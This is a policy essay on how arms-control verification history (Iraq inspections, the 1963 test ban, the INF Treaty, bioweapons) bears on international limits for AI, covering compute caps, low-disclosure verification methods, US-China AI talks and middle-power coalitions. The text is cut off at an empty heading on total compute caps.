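After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, suggest that Iraq was instead protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam. Inspectors who searched his palaces would have learned about his security, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

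Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This goes further than their evidence, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on naval ratios but failed to limit aircraft or armies. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another". Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from building airliners to building bombers. Armies were hard to limit because conscription let a country expand them quickly.

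Inspections could have solved this. The Allies had inspected Germany closely under the Treaty of Versailles, and even France admitted that the inspections had worked. But Britain refused to be inspected itself because inspections would have revealed its shortage of military supplies to France as well as to potential enemies. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and French leaders might have stopped believing the promise if they had known about the shortage.

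### The 1963 test ban

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They needed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a test by carrying it out in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but experts disagreed about how practical it was.

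The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, but not underground tests.

France and China refused to sign the treaty. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960, and China didn't test one until October 1964, in the atmosphere. The three signatories that had the bomb, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, could keep developing weapons underground, but open-air tests were easier for newcomers. Because the failure to agree on inspections had left underground tests legal, the treaty restricted newcomers more than established nuclear powers, which gave France and China a good reason to stay out.

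### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because their launchers were mobile, so in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants that made stealth aircraft or radar. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

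The solution was a set of narrower checks, including one at a Soviet factory that made two similar missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage and a different second stage. As Coe and Vaynman describe, American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that could check the size of the second stage without anyone opening the container. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some violations, but the United States thought the checks were good enough.

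Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals but do little to weaken the country.

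By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile.

Coe and Vaynman's cases differ widely in period, weapon and type of state, so they show that the trade-off can matter in many settings, but not how often it is decisive. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, especially to hawks who reject every verification plan as too weak. Coe and Vaynman reply that without the trade-off, governments could accept all the inspections the hawks demanded. Accepting them would satisfy critics who sincerely worry about cheating, but those who oppose any treaty could always ask for more.

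### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Some technologies leave much more room than others between the access inspectors need and the access a state can safely allow. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means that inspectors need more access. States can safely allow less access when integration is high, because each visit exposes more unrelated secrets.

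Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time, so they studied 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements without serious inspection problems. | 16 cases, including warships and armoured vehicles. States reached many agreements, relying on spying or restricted inspections. |
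| Military use hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical weapons. States reached some agreements, with narrow limits or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. States reached only one agreement, which has no inspections. |

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union rejected the inspections it would have required. Eight years later, the two countries signed SALT I, which needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could count launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited launchers. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the separation of military missiles from space rockets. In the early 1960s both countries used similar rockets and launch pads for space flight and for war, but by the 1970s their military missiles were in underground silos. Both changes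 probably made missiles easier to limit, but it is hard to tell from the evidence how much each one mattered.

The pattern in the table fits the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe made the classifications themselves, and only five cases fall in the hardest group. They also left out components such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would place both in the hardest group, but they think states have had little to gain from limiting them. Advanced AI may be giving states more reason to do so.

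The hardest group contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and possessing biological weapons. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors would have to look closely at many laboratories to tell the difference, and the Soviet Union would not have allowed that. The United States signed anyway, because it had given up its own biological weapons and thought the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own weapons programme.

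Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies, wanting to protect their research, had strongly opposed inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme which concludes that the American government also opposed routine inspections in the 1990s, mainly to protect its work on defences against biological weapons. It opposed them even after learning how much the Soviet Union had cheated.

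Chemical companies had trade secrets too, but they accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments already regulated the chemical industry heavily, and that its technology was so mature that inspectors would find few secrets worth stealing. Frontier AI looks more like biotechnology in this respect, because its developers still gain a great deal from methods their competitors don't know.

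### What checks on AI training would disclose

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control through agreements, because its military and civilian uses are intertwined. Daley is more hopeful about monitoring how states train large models. Training requires thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so a large data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory. But the same data centre may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces.

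A treaty wouldn't need to distinguish military from civilian training if it applied the same limit to both. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar approach for the interwar years, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made tanks easier to detect but sacrificed cars and lorries too. A limit on only the largest training runs would do much less economic harm. Inspectors would still have to work near machines that hold commercial and military secrets.

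*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that a state used its declared chips as it said, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. The table combines some of the paper's proposed methods with the kinds of disclosure that Daley warns about.

| Check | What it could help prove | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
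| Chip counts | How much computing power a state has declared | How fast it could start a large project, and where it is short of chips |
| Power use | Whether a data centre is working about as hard as the state says | When large training runs start and stop, and how often equipment fails |
| Traffic between chips | Whether a job matches its description | How a company organises its training, or even the model itself |
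| Workload records | What a company trained, and with how much computing power | Its code, data and methods, unless the check protects them |

Chip counts and power readings reveal less to a rival than workload records do, but they are also weaker evidence of compliance. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy but not which model it is training. Unilateral monitoring has the same weakness. For example, Cottier and Bye's satellite-based estimate for the Horinger site was rough and could not show what the chips there were doing. Verifying a limit on training would therefore probably require the inspected state's cooperation.

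The INF scanner worked because the banned missile had a different shape from permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm. Inspectors would have to measure computing power instead.

Inspectors would also have to discover a prohibited training run in time. If they discover it only after the state has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have provided "information, not a warning". Coe and Vaynman's model rules out this situation by assuming short rounds.

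### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology doesn't always make agreement easier, even if software could find violations in satellite images or brief reports without anyone entering a building. Daley applies this warning to AI, where a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with information about hiring, power use and chip purchases. The rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better tools.

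Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which makes the first state more worried about espionage. The argument over muffled tests in 1963 followed a similar course.

The loop is plausible, but better analysis could make agreement easier or harder. It reduces both the access that inspectors need to detect cheating and the access that a state can safely give them. The room for a deal shrinks only if the second effect is larger. Satellites widened that room in the 1970s because they revealed missile launchers without giving inspectors access to anything else. AI tools would help most if they were better at finding hidden data centres from outside than at extracting secrets from compliance records,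 but nobody has shown whether they will be.

### Which side risks more

A leading state mainly needs to protect its methods. If a follower learned how the leader trains its best models, it could keep using that knowledge after the agreement ended. A follower has more reason to hide its weaknesses, as Britain did. An accurate count of China's chips could show American officials how much Chinese companies depend on smuggled or rented chips, and therefore where to tighten export controls.

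Coe and Vaynman report that in 1951 the CIA reached a mixed answer on whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more from mutual inspections. It expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research, where the Soviets knew little about American work.

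In Aarne and Petrie's example, cheating is worthwhile for a state with more than about a 74% chance of winning, so the follower has more reason than the leader to fear betrayal. A leader with a 70% chance might cross that threshold after discovering one serious weakness in its rival, but a follower with a 30% chance would have to learn enough to more than double its chance. If the follower stole the leader's methods, that would still be a real loss to the leader, but it would be less likely to make the follower abandon the agreement.

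The two states may therefore prefer different checks. The leader could accept chip counts more easily than close inspection of its training runs, while the follower might prefer the reverse. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights have already revealed part of what an inspector could learn, although they may keep their data and training code private. The same inspection rules could harm one side much more than the other.

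### Checks that disclose little

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The usual approach is to let a trusted computer examine sensitive data and report only whether the state complied.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check declarations about the jobs a data centre runs. The operator records enough about a job for a second, trusted data centre to run part of it again. If the results match, the second centre confirms the declaration and ideally releases nothing else. But both states would have to trust it not to leak information that might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

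States would also have to trust the chips. Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view of how a state uses them, but Baker and colleagues warn that states may not trust the suppliers. This would be a serious problem between the United States and China, because China would hardly rely on an American chip to protect its secrets, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's.

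*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design meant to avoid this problem. Devices attached to the network would record a data centre's traffic, and each state would provide chips it trusted, on which the jobs would be rerun. The system would compare the two sets of results and release only an agreed conclusion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar recording device. Engineers could in principle add either design to existing data centres, but neither has yet been tested against a government determined to defeat it.

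Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he cautions that this doesn't show a whole inspection system would be safe from a hostile state. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until research advances considerably. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government trying to hide something.

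Simpler checks are closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how trusted servers could estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply, which would reveal very little else. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be more invasive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspections are feasible today, but they need a lot of staff and can't monitor a data centre continuously.

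Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could also collect the sensitive information and report only on compliance. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that spies could not infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the monitoring body would instead give the United States and China everything it collected. Neither power would have to rely on the body's judgement, but each would see the other's secrets, and smaller members would have to reveal theirs to both.

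Most of these methods work only at sites that a state has declared. The draft treaty adopts challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention to look for hidden ones. These inspections let a member request a visit to any site in another member's territory. A government that wanted to hide a data centre might well put it on a military base, where inspectors would see the most secrets unrelated to AI. Negotiators would face the same objections that defeated "anytime anywhere" inspections in the 1980s.

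## Which AI commitments states have accepted so far

States have so far accepted mostly voluntary commitments about how governments use AI. No international AI commitment yet limits the computing power a state may use or the models its companies may train, so none needs inspectors yet.

| Instrument | Legal status | Main duty | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Binding treaty, once in force | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada | China and Russia |
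| REAIM declarations on military AI, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary | Keep humans responsible for military AI, and test it | About 60 states in 2023 and in 2024, and 35 of the 85 present in 2026 | China in 2024, and both China and the United States in 2026 |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary | Review weapons legally, and be able to switch off systems that misbehave | 58 states by the end of 2024 | China, Russia and India |
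| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Recommendation | Complete the elements of a possible agreement | 164 states voted for it | Six voted against, including the United States and Russia, and China abstained |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, 2025 | Set up by the General Assembly | None for states; experts assess the evidence and governments discuss it | 117 states, including China, voted to appoint the panel in February 2026 | The United States and Paraguay voted against |

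The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and each country that joins can choose how to apply it to private companies. A leading state could therefore ratify it and continue almost everything that worries its rivals. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only if the members invite it after the treaty takes effect.

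The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's declaration, in The Hague. The United States also endorsed the second, in Seoul, but China did not. Neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, although it contained only voluntary principles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

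The American declaration also lost some of its content as more states joined. Its first version included a provision that states keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

The UN panel has 40 experts and covers only non-military AI. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025. But when the Assembly appointed the members six months later, the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Chatham House, a British research institute, doubts that such bodies can do much against the will of powerful states. It also warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus can reduce an AI text to only what no state objects to.

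### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its roughly 130 members include the states with the most advanced weapons, among them the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new agreement.

In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025, 42 states said the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations, but the members could adopt it as a new protocol only by consensus.

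The United States and Russia argue that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. China has said it would support a ban, but its 2018 definition covers only weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what humans expected of them. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and banning it would leave China free to build almost any autonomous weapon it might use.

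Most countries would go further, and they can say so in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, with the United States in favour. Two years later the United States voted against a similar text, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. These large majorities put some pressure on the states that object, but the resolutions don't oblige any state to give up a weapon.

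### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, as part of trade talks in the United States. During Xi's visit to Washington at the time, both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

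In its statement, the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement used "AI" throughout. The two governments have not settled what to call the technology, so they are probably some way from defining which systems an agreement would cover.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Both questions were still unanswered in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

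Having a communication channel doesn't oblige a government to use it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a line for such emergencies. An AI incident would be even harder to report, because a government that admitted losing control of a model would reveal a weakness to its rival.

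The governments planned to hold the next session of the dialogue in November. When a reporter asked on 8 October for a date, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. A month later Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes described the talks as still due on 17 November.

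Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met two days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and talked about superintelligence without going into what it means. The accounts of the summit describe a conversation between the leaders but don't mention a separate session where officials compared testing methods, so it is uncertain whether the scheduled exchange took place as the governments had planned.

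The most specific outcome was a pledge about military AI. Bessent gives two versions of it in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the second, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first would require a person to approve every target that a drone picks, while the second would let drones pick their own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

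The pledge extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments were easy to make because commanders have little desire to hand such decisions to software, and no rival could check whether they had done so.

China and the US have agreed to talk about AI and, in vague terms, to keep people in charge of their armies, but neither commitment is binding. The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but governments normally use memorandums for commitments they do not want to make legally binding. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

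### How each government explains its position

American officials say their country's lead in AI keeps it safe. Bessent told CNBC after the summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to stay ahead, and that the military pledge was unrelated to this competition. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him as intending to "leave it exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard.

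Chinese officials have called for equality in AI governance. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua. He said talks with the United States would help build a relationship based on respect, fairness and equal standing. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the ministry repeated China's objection to exclusive groupings on AI, Yicai reported.

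We might expect such statements from a leading state and a following state. The United States would have one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, where its advantage in chips gives it no extra votes, while China can often find a majority there. But China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed. This doesn't fit Dodge and Hochberg's view that China wants arms control to slow the leader down, because a state with that aim would have voted for the resolution. China may have abstained because it expects to want those weapons itself.

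Chatham House argues that the United States and China have different reasons to avoid an enforceable agreement. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The claim about China is more convincing for training methods and military systems than for weights, which many Chinese companies publish.

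Some Americans in the industry want their government to do more. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Such tools would make it possible to ask China to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei proposes legislation for frontier labs that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A 90-day wait is close to the lag Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model, so it could use up most of the American lead if Chinese labs didn't wait as well.

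### Does power predict who joins?

If power decided which agreements states join, the strongest states would accept commitments that constrain them little and refuse the rest. Much of the table fits this pattern. The United States signed a convention that leaves out national security and endorsed a declaration on military AI that it had written. In February 2026, the same month as the A Coruña summit, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration from another AI summit, in New Delhi, on voluntary cooperation to spread the benefits of AI.

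The United States supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but opposed one in 2025, and it endorsed REAIM declarations in 2023 and 2024 but refused the one in 2026. Its position relative to China didn't change enough over those years to explain the reversals. The more obvious cause is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. A change of leader doesn't explain China's refusal in Seoul in 2024, because Xi had also been in charge the year before.

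Weak states don't always join, either. Fifty of the 85 countries in A Coruña declined to endorse the text, and hardly any of those 50 are AI powers. Burundi voted with the United States and Russia on autonomous weapons, and Paraguay was the only country to join the United States in opposing the UN panel. Such votes may reflect a government's relations with other governments more than its share of the world's chips.

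Domestic politics explains some choices that the balance of power does not. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's rules on general-purpose models because they feared for their own companies. It also reports that AI companies badly outmatch their regulators. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026, while Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years. A government that relies on companies to tell it what their models can do will find it hard to negotiate limits on those models, however powerful it is relative to other states.

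Disbelief in the danger may matter as much as the balance of power. Chatham House says AI is still a peripheral concern for most decision-makers, and that serious international rules may come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader who sees no danger refuses equal terms however the treaty is drafted. A refusal by the United States could therefore come from wanting to protect its lead or from seeing no need for the treaty.

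If the United States resists binding commitments mainly because its officials doubt the danger, a serious accident could change its policy within weeks. If it mainly wants to protect its lead over China, an accident would have to frighten officials more than the thought of China catching up. The commitments so far don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has yet asked either country to sign a text that would cap its models or chips.

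### What treaties can do without the strongest states

States can write a treaty without the great powers, as they did with landmines. In 1996, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak rules on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the convention. They finished it in about a year. The United States joined the final talks and asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The others refused, and it stayed out of the treaty, as did Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Some governments and campaigners would now like to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way.

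Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. Researchers recorded about 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and similar explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though the number later rose again with new wars. The ban was only partly responsible for the decline, because clearance teams would have removed many mines without it. Its effect on non-members is harder to establish. The United States, a non-member, stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and in 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

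As the threat from Russia grew, five states that border it left the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, which reduced the membership from 166 to 161. Russia was not bound by the treaty and had been laying mines across Ukraine. Ukraine couldn't leave under the treaty's rules because it was already at war, but it declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations.

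This looks like Verdier's calculation in reverse, with membership no longer worth going without the weapon as the rivalry intensified. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. The five that left had the same NATO guarantee as Norway, so protection alone didn't keep them in, although it seems to have helped keep states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban among weaker states can last for decades, but its members may reconsider it once they start to fear a stronger neighbour that never joined.

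The treaty banning nuclear weapons has broader terms but has achieved less in practice. It took effect in January 2021 and had 74 members by late 2025, none of which had nuclear weapons. Members must not host other states' nuclear weapons or help anyone build them, and they have promised to assist people harmed by nuclear tests.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope it will make the weapons shameful, as the earlier ban did for mines, and lead banks and pension funds to stop investing in the companies that make them. The United States took this seriously enough to write to members in 2020, shortly before the treaty took effect, urging them to withdraw. But every nuclear-armed state has kept its weapons.

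The difference between the two treaties probably depends largely on what each member gains from its own restraint. A country that gives up mines has safer fields even if Russia keeps its own, but one that never had a nuclear bomb gains nothing new by promising not to build one, unless its promise influences the countries that have them. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, because Brazil and Norway would be no safer from a dangerous American or Chinese model if they agreed not to train such models themselves.

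### Middle powers going first

A coalition of middle powers would therefore need a way to change what the two leaders do. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, and that cooperation on AI would spare them having to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) make a much more ambitious proposal in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their coalition would first ban dangerous AI research among its own members, then restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The pressure would increase as more countries joined, until even a superpower would be better off joining.

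The Chemical Weapons Convention put somewhat similar pressure on the United States by threatening American chemical exports. Aarne and Petrie's model gives an idea of how much pressure an AI coalition would need. In the basic example, the leader would accept an equal pact if the penalty for racing were just over 0.08. If chip controls have strengthened its lead, the penalty has to exceed 0.215. The Netherlands and Japan have withheld chipmaking machines from China, which may therefore have made it harder to push the United States into an agreement later.

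The same states could in theory put pressure on the United States too, since its companies depend on foreign factories for most of their advanced chips. But this would be very risky for them. Many rely on American troops for their defence, and the American government could retaliate by blocking exports of the light source for ASML's best machines, which ASML makes in California.

States also have leverage when they control access to customers. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Chatham House notes, although Europe has few frontier developers of its own. Companies accept such rules because they want to sell in Europe, whether or not their home government has signed anything. But the code is voluntary and hotly contested, and it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or sells to its own army. Chatham House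 adds that few countries outside Europe have copied the EU's approach, and that critics say EU policymakers have no "skin in the game".

The basic objection is that a coalition like this would at first bind only the countries that matter least. It would be easy to form because its members have little to give up. For the same reason, the founders would gain little if the others never joined, which makes Gruber's mechanism hard to trigger.

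Recruitment could also be difficult. Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about getting chips, data and models than about regulating them, and that middle powers are less willing to accept strict rules because they worry about losing access. Such countries would risk their supply of American or Chinese AI by joining a coalition that penalised either power. The United States has already offered them an alternative in Pax Silica, whose members exchange economic benefits without having to limit AI. Anton Leicht, whom Chatham House cites, thinks coalitions built on such exchanges might eventually prove stronger than those built on shared values. If he is right, middle powers may have more influence as suppliers inside an American coalition than as founders of their own.

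Before the United States or China is ready, other states could still agree on definitions, test verification methods on their own data centres, and write a text that the two powers could later take up. This would take few resources and provoke nobody, but both powers would be free to ignore the result, as they have ignored the ban on landmines.

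## Terms that could keep an AI agreement balanced

Before the United States and China could sign a treaty limiting AI, they would have to agree on what to limit and what each side gets in return. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any member from getting far ahead of the others in AI. Under a narrower sovereignty guarantee, a state may get as far ahead as it can, but it promises that its AI progress won't threaten other states' security or undermine their nuclear deterrents.

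A follower should prefer a balance-of-power guarantee, because it would otherwise have to trust a much stronger state to keep its word. A leader should prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. Most of the terms researchers have proposed aim at balance, so they require more of the leader.

### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute limits how many calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train a model. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek used about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

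An equal cap on the size of training runs would take more from the leader, which could no longer use its extra chips for larger ones. The follower would give up its own biggest runs but would no longer have to match the leader's. Inspectors would have to compare what developers declare with what their chips did, and might learn secrets while doing so. Governments have little practice at such checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check the training compute that companies report.

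A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms become more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. The second estimate comes from a statistical model. The same researchers also looked for individual models that matched older ones with less compute, and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold. The median was about tenfold a year, but they had few cases and consider this method quite unreliable.

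If algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years allow models that would have needed 4 to 36 times as much compute when the treaty began. The cap would do little to slow these gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that limiting developers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations it catalogues. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms, though such research would be much harder to monitor than a large data centre.

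Supporters of caps reply that members can revise them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests changing the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Under the draft treaty, monitoring medium-sized runs would help officials notice such progress and adjust the limits.

This works in theory, but the limit could soon become very low. To offset improvements in algorithms, a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² within about two and a half years at the fastest rate in the report's range, or six and a half years at the slowest. By the draft treaty's estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a 10²² FLOP run in about a week.

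According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the first problem would be hidden sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Enforcing even the original cap would therefore depend on spies, whistleblowers and chip records as well as satellites.

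Advancing the frontier may also take less compute than negotiators had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would take about 16 weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, although whoever ran them would also need Anthropic's methods.

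Members might also disagree about whether to raise or lower a cap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and some experts want to raise this to 10²⁶ because developers use more compute every year. That makes sense for a rule meant to single out the largest models, but a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold. The Act allows updates but contains no formula for them, and two rival states would probably want one before signing a treaty.

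Finke expects an agreement to raise its cap in stages as AI becomes safer to develop. Each increase would first help the state with the most spare chips. A follower would therefore care about when the cap rises as well as its starting level.

### Caps on total compute

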